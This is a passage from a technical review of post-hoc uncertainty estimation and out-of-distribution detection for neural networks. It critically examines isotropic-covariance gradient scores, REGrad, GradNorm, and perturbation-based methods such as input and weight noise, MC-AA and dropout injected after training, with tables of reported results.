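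They tested the argument with small networks on three classification problems in the plane, each with a symmetric boundary between the classes. They estimated one covariance from the top half of the data and another from the bottom half. The table gives the ratio of the average uncertainty in the top half to that in the bottom half, which should be near 1.

| Problem | Isotropic | Estimated from the top half | Estimated from the bottom half |
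|---|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary | 0.93 | 0.21 | 4.56 |
| XOR (classes alternate between the four quadrants) | 1.45 | 0.62 | 4.39 |
| Concentric rings | 1.06 | 0.05 | 19.10 |

Substitute data can clearly cause severe distortion, though leaving out exactly half of the input space is an extreme case. Grünefeld and colleagues describe the isotropic ratios as close to 1 throughout, but on XOR the ratio is 1.45, almost as far from symmetry as the 0.62 from the top half.

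Their other experiment is more realistic. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories. They then estimated covariances for its last layer, each from 200 posts on either science, computers, recreation or talk topics such as politics. The reference uncertainty used a covariance estimated from all these samples pooled. They compared the other scores with this reference by rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores order the inputs identically. The correlation was 0.979 for isotropic uncertainty, 0.920 to 0.962 for the single-topic estimates and 0.984 for a representative sample.

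Combining topics did not reliably help. Grünefeld and colleagues used the coefficient of variation to measure how unevenly each method departed from the reference across topics. Lower is better, and it was 0.21 for isotropy and 0.13 for the representative sample. Only two of the ten combinations of two or three topics did better than isotropy, and one three-topic combination reached 0.54. Someone without the training data can't tell in advance which combination will work.

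The reference in this experiment may favour isotropy because it came from a limited pool of samples rather than the full training set and included a prior that treats all weights alike. More examples would increase the data's influence relative to the prior, so a covariance from the full training set would probably be less isotropic. The results support assuming isotropy over using a badly chosen sample, but a user who has a representative sample should use it.

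### The directions that training data determines

Grünefeld and colleagues also argue that assuming an isotropic covariance becomes more accurate in large networks. The curvature of the log posterior typically has a few very large eigenvalues, which correspond to well-determined directions in weight space, and many near zero. In the directions with near-zero eigenvalues, the posterior stays close to the prior. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, amounts to an isotropic prior, so most of the covariance should look isotropic.

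When ResNet-18 is trained on CIFAR-10, each image adds a matrix of rank at most 9 to the Fisher information, one less than the number of classes. The 50,000 training images can therefore determine at most 450,000 directions in parameter space, about 4% of the 11 million. By this local measure, the data provides no information about the rest.

But the gradients of the log-probabilities at a training image lie within that 4%, because the Fisher information consists of products of those same gradients. Isotropy is accurate for most directions but inaccurate for these. An unfamiliar input can have a large gradient component outside them, which should make it uncertain, but an isotropic covariance treats components inside and outside them alike.

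Suppose two directions each have a prior variance of 1, and the data adds 100 units of information about the first and none about the second. A familiar input has the gradient (3, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (0, 2). The table compares an isotropic covariance with two that use the training data.

| Covariance | Variance in the two directions | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
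| Isotropic | 1 and 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.0099 and 1 | 0.089 | 4 |
| Effect of label noise | 0.0098 and 0 | 0.088 | 0 |

The Bayesian posterior ranks the two inputs correctly, but the isotropic estimate reverses them. The last row follows a regression estimator from *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026), with the noise variance set to 1. This estimator measures how much a prediction would vary if the training labels had different random errors. Labels can't affect a direction that no training example uses, so the estimator assigns that direction zero variance.

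Real inputs are less clear-cut than this example. When Nodet and George removed one class from the training data, their estimator identified test images of that class with an average AUROC of 80% on MNIST and 69% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Using the training data therefore helps, but the result also depends on which source of variation the covariance represents.

Assuming an isotropic posterior can also work well for detection even when the assumption is inaccurate. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that the Fisher information usually has a few extremely large eigenvalues, which is strong evidence against isotropy. But it proposes replacing the curvature with the identity matrix, and Grünefeld and colleagues cite this method as detecting OOD inputs better than several Laplace approximations that estimate the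 curvature from data.

### Tests against a sampled posterior

Grünefeld and colleagues checked the approximation directly on small networks. They sampled weights from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which is too slow for large networks, and computed the variance of the predictions. The table gives the rank correlation of this variance with the squared gradient norm and with the Laplace estimate, which uses the curvature from the training data.

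| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classification, XOR | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Classification, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, linear | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In classification, the training data hardly improved the estimate. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the curvature matters little there, and they attribute this to the sigmoid function, which compresses the outputs. The algebra makes their explanation precise. If *z* is the logit of a two-class network, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)\nabla z$, so

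$$g^\top \Sigma\, g = p^2(1-p)^2\,\big(\nabla z^\top \Sigma\, \nabla z\big)$$

The covariance affects only the second factor. Every choice of Σ gives low uncertainty to confident predictions and high uncertainty near the class boundary, so the resulting estimates will tend to correlate with one another and with the reference. But $p(1-p)$ is also the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. A stricter test of isotropy would measure how much information the squared gradient norm adds beyond $p(1-p)$ alone.

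Regression outputs have no such factor, and the isotropy assumption worked less well for them. The largest eigenvalue of the curvature was about 15,000 times the smallest on the nonlinear problem, compared with 3.2 times on the linear one. Since the Laplace estimate uses the same first-order expansion, Grünefeld and colleagues attribute most of the error to the isotropy assumption.

They also tested whether the approximation improves with network size, using networks with 12 to about a million parameters on the rings problem. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the smallest network, fell as low as 0.66 for one with about 17,000 parameters, and rose again to 0.87 for the largest. Larger networks required a different reference, mean-field variational inference, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior. With this reference, the rank correlation was at least 0.96 at every size up to 67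 million parameters.

The evidence from the larger networks is weaker than it looks. Mean-field inference assumes that the weights vary independently, which is half of the isotropy assumption, so it can't reveal errors caused by ignoring correlations between weights. The ordinary correlation, which depends on the values as well as their order, also fell from 0.79 at about 266,000 parameters to 0.70 at 67 million, although Grünefeld and colleagues describe the overall trend as steadily improving.

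## REGrad: a gradient score for any pre-trained classifier

The Bayesian argument leaves open how a gradient score should weight the classes, which layers it should include, and whether noise in the input helps. REGrad ("root-normalized expected gradient"), which Wang and Ji published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, is one set of answers. It makes three changes to ExGrad, and a high score means that the input is unfamiliar. Calculating the score requires only the network and the input, but someone must choose its settings.

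### The algorithm

For one image, the full method has five steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add a little random noise to each one (a standard deviation of 0.02).
2. For each class *c*, compute the gradient of $\ln p_c$ for the original and for every copy, and average the 101 gradient vectors.
3. Divide the averaged gradient into layers and compute the squared L2 norm for each layer.
4. Multiply the value for layer *l* by $e^{\lambda l}$, where *l* counts upwards from the input and λ is a positive constant, and add up the layers.
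5. Multiply each class's total by $\sqrt{p_c}$ and add up the classes.

If $\bar g_{c,l}$ is the averaged gradient for class *c* and layer *l*, the score is

$$U(x) = \sum_c \sqrt{p_c}\,\sum_l e^{\lambda l}\,\|\bar g_{c,l}\|_2^2$$

Wang and Ji define the layer weights for ordinary norms, not squared ones, so it is slightly unclear whether they square the norms before or after summing over layers. Squaring first fits their results better, because the formula above then reduces to REGrad without layer weights when λ is zero, and they report identical AUROCs for the two.

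They also mention a shortcut for the second step that averages the copies' probabilities and then computes a single gradient. The result differs slightly, because copies that give class *c* a higher probability then count for more.

### What the square root changes

ExGrad weights each class by its probability. Wang and Ji were concerned that a very probable class would outweigh the others, whose gradients may contain information about nearby decision boundaries. Taking the square root of the probabilities makes the weights more equal. For classes with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the ratio of the weights falls from 18 to about 4.

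The effect is easiest to see in the last layer, where the earlier formula for $\|\nabla \ln p_c\|^2$ gives

$$U_{\text{last}}(x) = \|h\|_2^2\,\sum_c \sqrt{p_c}\,\Big(1 - 2p_c + \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

(If the layer has bias terms, $\|h\|_2^2$ becomes $\|h\|_2^2 + 1$.) For the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the top class contributes about half of ExGrad's value, computed with L1 norms, but only 2% of REGrad's. Wang and Ji point out that the top class still has the largest weight. But its squared gradient is so small that nearly all of REGrad's score comes from the unlikely classes.

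This makes REGrad sensitive to how the network distributes the small probabilities. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top class a probability of 0.99. ExGrad's output factor is 0.0198 if the remaining 0.01 all goes to one other class, and 0.0199 if it is spread evenly over the other nine. REGrad's output factor is 0.20 in the first case and 0.59 in the second. This could help if unfamiliar images get small probabilities on many classes while familiar ones resemble only one or two other classes. Generalised entropy (GEN) magnifies small probabilities in a similar way, without gradients.

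The square root can also make REGrad rank inputs incorrectly. In the earlier example, a familiar input had probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and a feature length of 10, and an unfamiliar one had (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and a length of 6. The Fisher trace ranked them correctly, at 18.5 and 23.8. The last-layer version of REGrad gives 78 and 41, so the familiar input looks more uncertain. This happens because the square root reduces the difference between the output factors, but the feature length still enters as a square. REGrad should therefore do worst on networks where familiar inputs have much longer features.

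### Why favour late layers and average over noise?

Early layers detect edges and textures, which unfamiliar images also contain, whereas late layers respond to patterns that separate the classes. Wang and Ji therefore expect gradients in late layers to be more informative about epistemic uncertainty. How much more weight late layers get depends on the depth of the network as well as on λ. If *l* counts every layer, λ = 0.2 gives the last layer of an 18-layer network 30 times the weight of the first. With λ = 0.4 and 152 layers, the last ten layers have 98% of the total weight.

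The noisy copies are meant to smooth out gradients that change erratically between almost identical images. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image to show more clearly which pixels influenced a prediction. Wang and Ji also justify the copies with their proposition that gradients nearly vanish everywhere near a familiar input, but the proposition holds only under narrow conditions.

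It is not obvious that averaging should help. For any set of gradient vectors $g_i$ with average $\bar g$,

$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \text{average of } \|g_i\|^2 \;-\; \text{average of } \|g_i - \bar g\|^2$$

Averaging before taking the norm subtracts the variation between copies from the score. If gradients are more erratic for unfamiliar images, as *Gradient Short-Circuit* found, this lowers their scores more than those of familiar images and makes them harder to detect. Averaging the squared norms would keep this variation. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

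### Tests on unfamiliar images

Wang and Ji trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on house numbers, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100. They tested each network on two OOD datasets and repeated everything three times. The OOD datasets included Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) and LSUN (photographs of scenes and rooms). The table gives the average AUROC and includes the last-layer version of REGrad, without noise, wherever Wang and Ji report it.

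| Trained on | OOD images | Entropy | ExGrad | REGrad, last layer only | Full REGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 88.9% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 89.8% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 88.6% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 89.1% | 88.3% | – | 90.4% |
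| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 53.4% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 42.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.1% |

Full REGrad did better than entropy and ExGrad on all eight pairs. Wang and Ji report averages that combine AUROC and AUPR. For the networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average is 94.56% for REGrad, 92.70% for entropy and 91.86% for ExGrad. For those trained on house numbers and CIFAR-100, it is 85.91% for REGrad, 68.83% for entropy and 81.02% for ExGrad.

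Nearly all of the 17-point lead over entropy in the second average comes from the CIFAR-100 network. REGrad leads entropy by 33 points on that network, but by only 1.6 points on the network trained on house numbers. Over the six pairs that don't involve the CIFAR-100 network, the lead in AUROC is consistent but small, averaging about 1.5 points. How much REGrad improves on entropy in general therefore depends heavily on whether the CIFAR-100 results are typical.

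The comparison includes entropy and an output factor, but it leaves out the obvious competitors based on the level of the logits or on the features, such as the energy score, ASH or GradNorm's product with a different output factor. These scores need only a forward pass and could be especially useful where the probabilities fail, as they did on CIFAR-100. Wang and Ji also don't report the FPR95, so their results don't show how many unfamiliar images REGrad would accept at the usual threshold.

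### Predicting mistakes and choosing what to label

REGrad's advantage almost disappears when the task is to predict the network's mistakes on familiar images. Its average rAULC over the four networks is 0.904, compared with 0.902 for entropy and 0.897 for ExGrad. On CIFAR-100, where REGrad had its largest lead in OOD detection, entropy was slightly better at predicting mistakes (0.863 against 0.858). Wang and Ji attribute the small differences to the fact that aleatoric uncertainty also predicts mistakes, and entropy already measures it well.

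Their third test was active learning, which uses a score to choose which unlabelled images to label next. This tests epistemic uncertainty more directly, because labels for unfamiliar images should improve the network more than labels for ambiguous ones. Wang and Ji trained a small network on 20 labelled images for MNIST, 500 each for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and 1,000 for CIFAR-100. In each of ten rounds, they added the 20 to 500 highest-scoring images, depending on the dataset, and trained the network again.

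Averaged over all rounds and datasets, accuracy was 48.83% with REGrad, 47.11% with ExGrad and 46.03% with entropy. Most of REGrad's lead over ExGrad comes from MNIST, where accuracy was 75.3% with REGrad and 69.9% with ExGrad. These figures varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.2 points. On the other three datasets, REGrad led ExGrad by an average of only 0.5 points.

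The NEGrad baseline makes even these differences hard to interpret. NEGrad is the length of the average gradient that, as shown earlier, is exactly zero for every input, so it can rank images only by numerical error. It still reached an average accuracy of 46.91%, better than entropy and almost as good as ExGrad. Wang and Ji do not report a comparison with random selection. If random selection also reached about 47%, most of the scores in the experiment would be useless for choosing images, and only REGrad's lead of about two points would remain.

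### Where the improvement comes from

Wang and Ji added their three changes to ExGrad one at a time. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against house numbers, where the gains were largest, and the average over all eight pairs.

| Version | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | Average of eight pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ExGrad | 79.99% | 88.3% |
| REGrad, all layers weighted equally | 81.43% | 89.5% |
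| With layer weights | 87.32% | 90.6% |
| With layer weights and noisy copies | 88.06% | 91.1% |

The new class weights and squared norms helped on every pair, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. The layer weights helped a lot on the pair in the table but added only 0.4 points on average on the other seven. Noisy copies added 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 against house numbers and less than 0.8 elsewhere, so subtracting the variation between copies at least did not hurt detection.

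Wang and Ji also tested the limit of infinite λ, which uses only the last layer. On the seven pairs they report, the last layer alone had an average AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 89.5% for all layers weighted equally and 90.7% for the chosen λ. Including the earlier layers therefore improves AUROC by only about one percentage point, and only when the layers are weighted well.

Last-layer REGrad is a simple function of the features and the probabilities, so it requires no backpropagation. On the same seven pairs, it did better than ExGrad computed on all layers (88.3%) and came within 1.6 points of the full method (91.2%). Wang and Ji don't discuss this, but someone with limited computing power could use the formula for $U_{\text{last}}$ and keep much of the benefit.

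The ablation doesn't separate the gradients' effect from the output factor's. Igoe and colleagues found that ExGrad's and GradNorm's output factors often did better alone than the full gradient scores. The same test for REGrad would use $\sum_c \sqrt{p_c}\,(1 - 2p_c + \sum_k p_k^2)$ alone as a score. Wang and Ji test only the older output factor, which is much less sensitive to small probabilities, so some of REGrad's lead on the smaller datasets may come from its own output factor.

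### Computing time

Full REGrad took 75.87 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.05 seconds for entropy, 18.54 for GradNorm and 34.72 for ExGrad. Without the noisy copies, REGrad took 29.27 seconds. The copies account for more than half the time but raise the average AUROC by only half a percentage point.

Part of the difference from entropy is due to software. Wang and Ji processed images one at a time for the gradient methods and in batches of 32 for the others. A better implementation could reduce the gap.

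A more basic limitation is that REGrad needs a separate gradient for every class, so CIFAR-10 requires ten backward passes per image and ImageNet would require 1,000. Wang and Ji report no experiments on ImageNet. A user could leave out classes with very low probabilities, but the square root increases the influence of those classes, so this shortcut would have to be tested first.

### Was GradNorm's score read in the wrong direction?

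GradNorm performs badly in these experiments. Its AUROC is between 10.6% and 27.5% on all eight pairs, so it separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order.

The likely explanation is that Wang and Ji counted a large GradNorm value as a sign of unfamiliarity. Under their theory, large gradients indicate unfamiliar inputs, which is correct for ExGrad. But Huang and colleagues designed GradNorm so that a high value indicates a familiar input. Igoe and colleagues used it that way on a network trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, and got an AUROC of 92.6%. Wang and Ji report 24.5% for the same pair of datasets.

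Other results in the same experiments support this explanation. GradNorm's rAULC is negative on all four networks, so large values also went with correct predictions. Wang and Ji's printed formula for "ExGrad V Term" is GradNorm's output factor, which is large for confident predictions. But ExGrad V Term has an AUROC of 97.7% on MNIST against Omniglot, where GradNorm has 16.5%, so Wang and Ji must have either reversed the output factor or used a different formula from the one they print.

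Reversing GradNorm gives AUROCs between 72.5% and 89.4%. The average is 81.4%, about the same as entropy's 81.1% and well below REGrad's 91.1%. On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, reversed GradNorm reaches 89.33%, slightly above REGrad's 88.06%, though the difference is smaller than GradNorm's standard deviation between runs. REGrad is ahead by 2 to 21 points on the other seven pairs.

The correction therefore doesn't overturn the main result, but it does change its size. Wang and Ji report that REGrad improves on NEGrad, UNGrad and GradNorm by 30% to 60% on average. In AUROC, its average lead over GradNorm is 73 points as published and 10 points after the reversal. The comparison with NEGrad means little, since that score has no real content. (UNGrad averages the gradient norms with equal weight for every class.)

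### The CIFAR-100 network

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, entropy had an AUROC of 53.4% against house numbers and 42.3% against LSUN, so the network was about as confident on house numbers as on familiar images, and more confident on LSUN. These values seem low. For a different CIFAR-100 network, *GAIA* lists 77.8% for the maximum softmax probability on Tiny ImageNet, whose images resemble CIFAR-100 much more than house numbers do. Before relying on REGrad's large lead over entropy, it would be useful to compare entropy's result with published figures for the same pair, for example from OpenOOD.

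The network may have been unusually overconfident on unfamiliar images, which is a more likely explanation than a simple mistake in the code for entropy. Four other methods based on the output probabilities had AUROCs between 50% and 57% on house numbers: the output factor, noise in the weights, dropout layers inserted after training, and small adversarial changes to the image. Entropy also predicted this network's mistakes better than any other score. If overconfidence is the cause, REGrad's large advantage is real but specific to networks of this kind.

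If the probabilities are barely informative, REGrad's last-layer score, $U_{\text{last}}$, must owe its AUROC of 86.7% to either the smallest probabilities or the feature length. The feature length seems to matter a great deal, because UNGrad's last-layer score depends almost entirely on it, and UNGrad did much better when the last layer had more weight. Its AUROC on house numbers was 44.3% with all layers weighted equally, and rose to 82.4% when Wang and Ji set λ to 0.7, which gives the last layer about half of the total weight.

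Since a high UNGrad value marks an input as unfamiliar, house numbers probably had longer feature vectors than CIFAR-100 images on this network. GradNorm relies on the opposite tendency, but here the squared feature length in REGrad would help. On a network where unfamiliar images have shorter features, the same factor would lower their scores. GradNorm's reversed result on this pair doesn't contradict this, because Wang and Ji computed GradNorm over all layers, and gradients in earlier layers may follow a different pattern.

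### Settings that a user must choose

REGrad's formula uses no training data, but Wang and Ji used data to choose its settings. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.3 for MNIST, 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for CIFAR-100. For the network trained on house numbers, they give 0.2 in one place and 0.3 in another. They tried noise levels from 0.01 to 0.05 and used 0.02 throughout. They say they picked these settings for overall performance across their experimental tasks. A user with only a finished network has no such tasks, so could not tell which value of λ works better.

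Changing λ by 0.05 in either direction changed the AUROC by less than 0.4 percentage points on every pair tested, and small changes to the noise level had even less effect. A default of about 0.3 would therefore probably have done nearly as well on the three smaller networks.

A default λ is harder to justify for other architectures, because its effect depends on the number of layers and on how one counts them, for instance whether a normalisation layer counts separately. The large gain from layer weights on CIFAR-100 also came from the deepest network. The last-layer version avoids the problem because it has no λ, and without noisy copies it has no settings. By the standard that Begon and Geurts applied to ODIN, full REGrad is data-free only if the user adopts its settings in advance.

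### Vision transformers and later evidence

Wang and Ji repeated part of the OOD experiment with vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | OOD images | GradNorm | ExGrad | Noise in the weights | REGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 53.0% | 92.4% | 89.1% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 72.8% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 56.3% | 85.5% | 84.4% | 90.2% |
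| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 63.8% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 88.4% |

These are REGrad's most convincing results against other gradient scores. It leads ExGrad by 3 to 6 points on every pair, including those where ExGrad already does well. But the comparison leaves out entropy, which gave puzzling results on CIFAR-100. Testing entropy on the CIFAR-100 transformer would help show whether the probabilities fail on this dataset in general or only with the ResNet-152.

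GradNorm behaves differently here, with all four AUROCs above 50%, so reversing the score would make it worse. Either large GradNorm values indicate unfamiliar images on these transformers, or Wang and Ji computed the score differently. The first possibility would be a serious problem for data-free detection, because a user without examples can't tell whether high or low scores indicate unfamiliar inputs. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* reports a similar problem with language models, where the relationship between gradient norm and correct answers sometimes reversed from one model to another.

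REGrad seems to have no independent replications so far, and no direct comparisons with newer methods. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) describes gradient norms as an effective approximation of epistemic uncertainty and cites Wang and Ji for this. But its comparison on detecting misclassified medical images, which covers seven other scores, doesn't include REGrad. The evidence for REGrad therefore consists of one team's experiments on small images, with at most 100 classes.

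## Perturbing the input or the weights

A user can change the input or the weights slightly, run the network again and measure how far the prediction moves, without computing a gradient. If the input is familiar, the prediction should barely change. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive for large robot-control models because they are often trained without dropout, and running several of them as an ensemble takes a lot of computation.

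### Random noise

The simplest method adds Gaussian noise to the input:

1. Run the network on the input and record the predicted probabilities.
2. Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and run the network again.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the noisy prediction and the original one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, 100 times in the experiments of Wang and Ji, and average the results.

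Weight noise follows the same steps but adds the noise to the weights. The two scores are

$$U_{\text{input}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta^*)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

$$U_{\text{weights}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,\theta^*+\delta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

where δ has mean zero and covariance σ²*I*. High values mean that the input is unfamiliar. The second formula is the Bayesian target *U*, with isotropic noise in place of the posterior. Input noise lacks this justification, as shown earlier.

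### Adversarial steps

Random noise mostly pushes an input in directions that hardly affect the prediction. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, instead move it in a direction chosen to change the prediction. Their method, MC-AA, applies to networks with two classes. It assigns the input an arbitrary label $\tilde y$, computes the gradient of the loss *J* with respect to the input, and creates about 20 altered inputs:

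$$x_\varepsilon = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,\tilde y)\big)$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the same amount. The step ε takes evenly spaced values from $-\varepsilon_{\max}$ to $\varepsilon_{\max}$, which moves the input to both sides of its original position. The score is the mutual information of the resulting predictions, computed as if each came from a different model, and a high score means high uncertainty. With two classes, the arbitrary choice of label doesn't affect the score, because the other label would only reverse the direction of each step and the range of steps is symmetric.

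MC-AA mainly measures how close an input is to the boundary between the classes. In a linear two-class model with weights *w*, a step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the logit by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ for every input. For small steps, the mutual information is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it ranks inputs exactly as the maximum probability does. An unfamiliar input far from the boundary therefore gets a low uncertainty score.

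Alarab and Prakoonwit tested MC-AA on networks that recognise illegal activity in Bitcoin transactions and Ethereum accounts. MC-AA identified the networks' mistakes with an AUROC of 80% on Bitcoin and 88% on Ethereum. Three methods that require special training reached at most 75% on Bitcoin. They did not compare MC-AA with the maximum probability. They chose $\varepsilon_{\max}$ on labelled validation data, and the best value was 0.1 for Bitcoin and 0.00081 for Ethereum, although they had standardised the features in both datasets.

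In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) present a more recent method, PRO. It uses gradient descent to search near the input for the point where the network is least confident, and takes the confidence there as the score. A high score means the input is familiar. The method relies on their observation that confidence falls more easily for OOD inputs. They report that PRO is the leading post-hoc method for small models on OpenOOD. However, each step of the search requires a backward pass.

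### Dropout inserted after training

Dropout perturbs a network by switching off random units, so there is no need to choose a noise level for each weight. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, add dropout layers to a regression network already trained without them. They run the network repeatedly on the same input and use the variance of its predictions as the uncertainty estimate.

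The dropout rate φ, the probability of switching off each unit, largely determines the size of this variance. Suppose the last layer computes $\sum_i w_i h_i$ and, as in common software, the remaining units are scaled up by $1/(1-\varphi)$ to keep the average unchanged. The variance is then

$$\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\sum_i (w_i h_i)^2$$

Raising φ from 0.01 to 0.5 makes the variance 99 times as large for every input, although the network's epistemic uncertainty has not increased. In this simple case, the ranking of inputs by variance stays the same.

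The rate also affects the predictions themselves. A network trained without dropout has not learned to cope with missing units, so high rates quickly make its predictions worse. Low rates preserve the predictions but give variances far smaller than the actual errors. Ledda and colleagues therefore multiply the variance by a constant,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{(y_n-\hat y_n)^2}{\hat\sigma_n^2}$$

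where $y_n$ is the correct value, $\hat y_n$ the prediction and $\hat\sigma_n^2$ the variance from dropout. If two validation examples have squared errors of 4 and 1 and variances of 0.02 and 0.01, *C* is 150. Both *C* and the rate come from a labelled validation set. They choose the rate that, after scaling, minimises the negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalises both large errors and variances that don't match them.

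On eight small regression datasets, scaling prevented the sharp drop in likelihood at low dropout rates. Networks with dropout inserted after training also predicted more accurately on average than networks trained with dropout. But the networks had only 50 or 100 hidden units, and Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that training with dropout made them underfit.

They then estimated the number of people in surveillance images with a convolutional network. They kept the dropout rate between 0.001 and 0.01 because errors grew quickly as it increased. Scaling again improved the likelihood considerably, but the resulting confidence intervals were poorly calibrated. The average gap between their stated and actual coverage was above 0.3 in most cases, where 0.5 is the worst possible. Adjusting *C* to balance intervals that were too wide against those that were too narrow reduced this gap with little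 loss in likelihood.

A user who only wants to rank inputs can leave out *C*, since multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the order. The user must still choose the dropout rate and where to insert the dropout layers. Ledda and colleagues did not test classification or OOD detection, so their results support inserted dropout as a calibrated error estimate for regression, but not as a data-free detector.

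### Sensitivity in dense regression

Dense regression predicts a number for every pixel, such as its distance from the camera. It usually provides no probabilities from which to compute entropy. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates uncertainty from the variance of each pixel's prediction under three kinds of change. The first is to flip or rotate the image, then reverse the change in the output. The second is to add Gaussian noise to an intermediate layer, and the third is to apply dropout there.

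They justify the variance with a form of Chebyshev's inequality. Let *Z* be the perturbed prediction, *Y* the correct value and $C = |\mathbb{E}[Z]-Y|$ the error of the average prediction. Then, for any margin *t* greater than *C*,

$$P(|Z-Y|\ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[Z]}{(t-C)^2}$$

The bound is correct but depends on the unknown error *C*. Suppose a network always predicts 3 metres for a pixel that is 5 metres away. The variance is zero, and the bound on the error is 2 metres, which is the error itself. A low variance therefore doesn't imply an accurate prediction, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

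The table gives the correlation between variance and absolute error across pixels. The first two columns are for networks that sharpen low-resolution images, and the third is for depth estimation.

| Method | SRGAN | SRResNet | Depth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations | 0.394 | 0.269 | 0.208 |
| Dropout added afterwards | 0.376 | 0.303 | 0.284 |
| Noise in an intermediate layer | 0.288 | 0.216 | 0.288 |
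| Dropout used in training | 0.379 | 0.322 | 0.134 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.326 | 0.206 | – |
| Network trained to predict its own error | 0.393 | 0.393 | – |

The methods that need no training were competitive on SRGAN, but a network trained to predict its own error did clearly better on SRResNet. The depth result overstates the training-free methods' advantage over dropout used in training, because the released depth network had dropout only near its output. Mi and colleagues expect that retraining it with dropout in intermediate layers would eliminate that advantage.

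Mi and colleagues also report each method at its best settings, and choosing those settings requires knowing the errors. Flips and rotations are the exception because they have no noise level to set, but they do require some judgement about the task. A depth network relies on the ground being at the bottom of the image, so Mi and colleagues used only horizontal flips for depth.

### Large differences between networks and datasets

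Wang and Ji tested four perturbation scores in the same experiments as REGrad. They inserted dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.4, and extended MC-AA to more classes by using the predicted class as the label. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | OOD images | Input noise | Weight noise | MC-AA | Inserted dropout | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 97.16% | 97.64% | 91.23% | 97.52% | 97.70% |
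| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.09% | 97.99% | 95.28% | 97.00% | 98.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 92.35% | 89.31% | 87.56% | 88.84% | 88.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 82.89% | 88.33% | 82.96% | 88.18% | 89.84% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 72.76% | 89.01% | 71.53% | 88.47% | 89.64% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 73.96% | 88.75% | 72.75% | 86.96% | 89.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 86.49% | 50.99% | 54.74% | 57.39% | 53.38% |
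| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.10% | 39.42% | 31.61% | 59.41% | 42.28% |

Input noise does slightly better than full REGrad when a CIFAR-10 network is tested against house numbers, but worse than chance when a CIFAR-100 network is tested against LSUN. On the same CIFAR-100 network with the same noise level, its AUROC differs by 45 points between the two OOD datasets, possibly because noise disturbs the large smooth areas in house numbers more than it disturbs detailed photographs. This would raise the scores of house numbers whether or not they are familiar, which would help detection when they are the OOD images and hurt it when the network trained on them.

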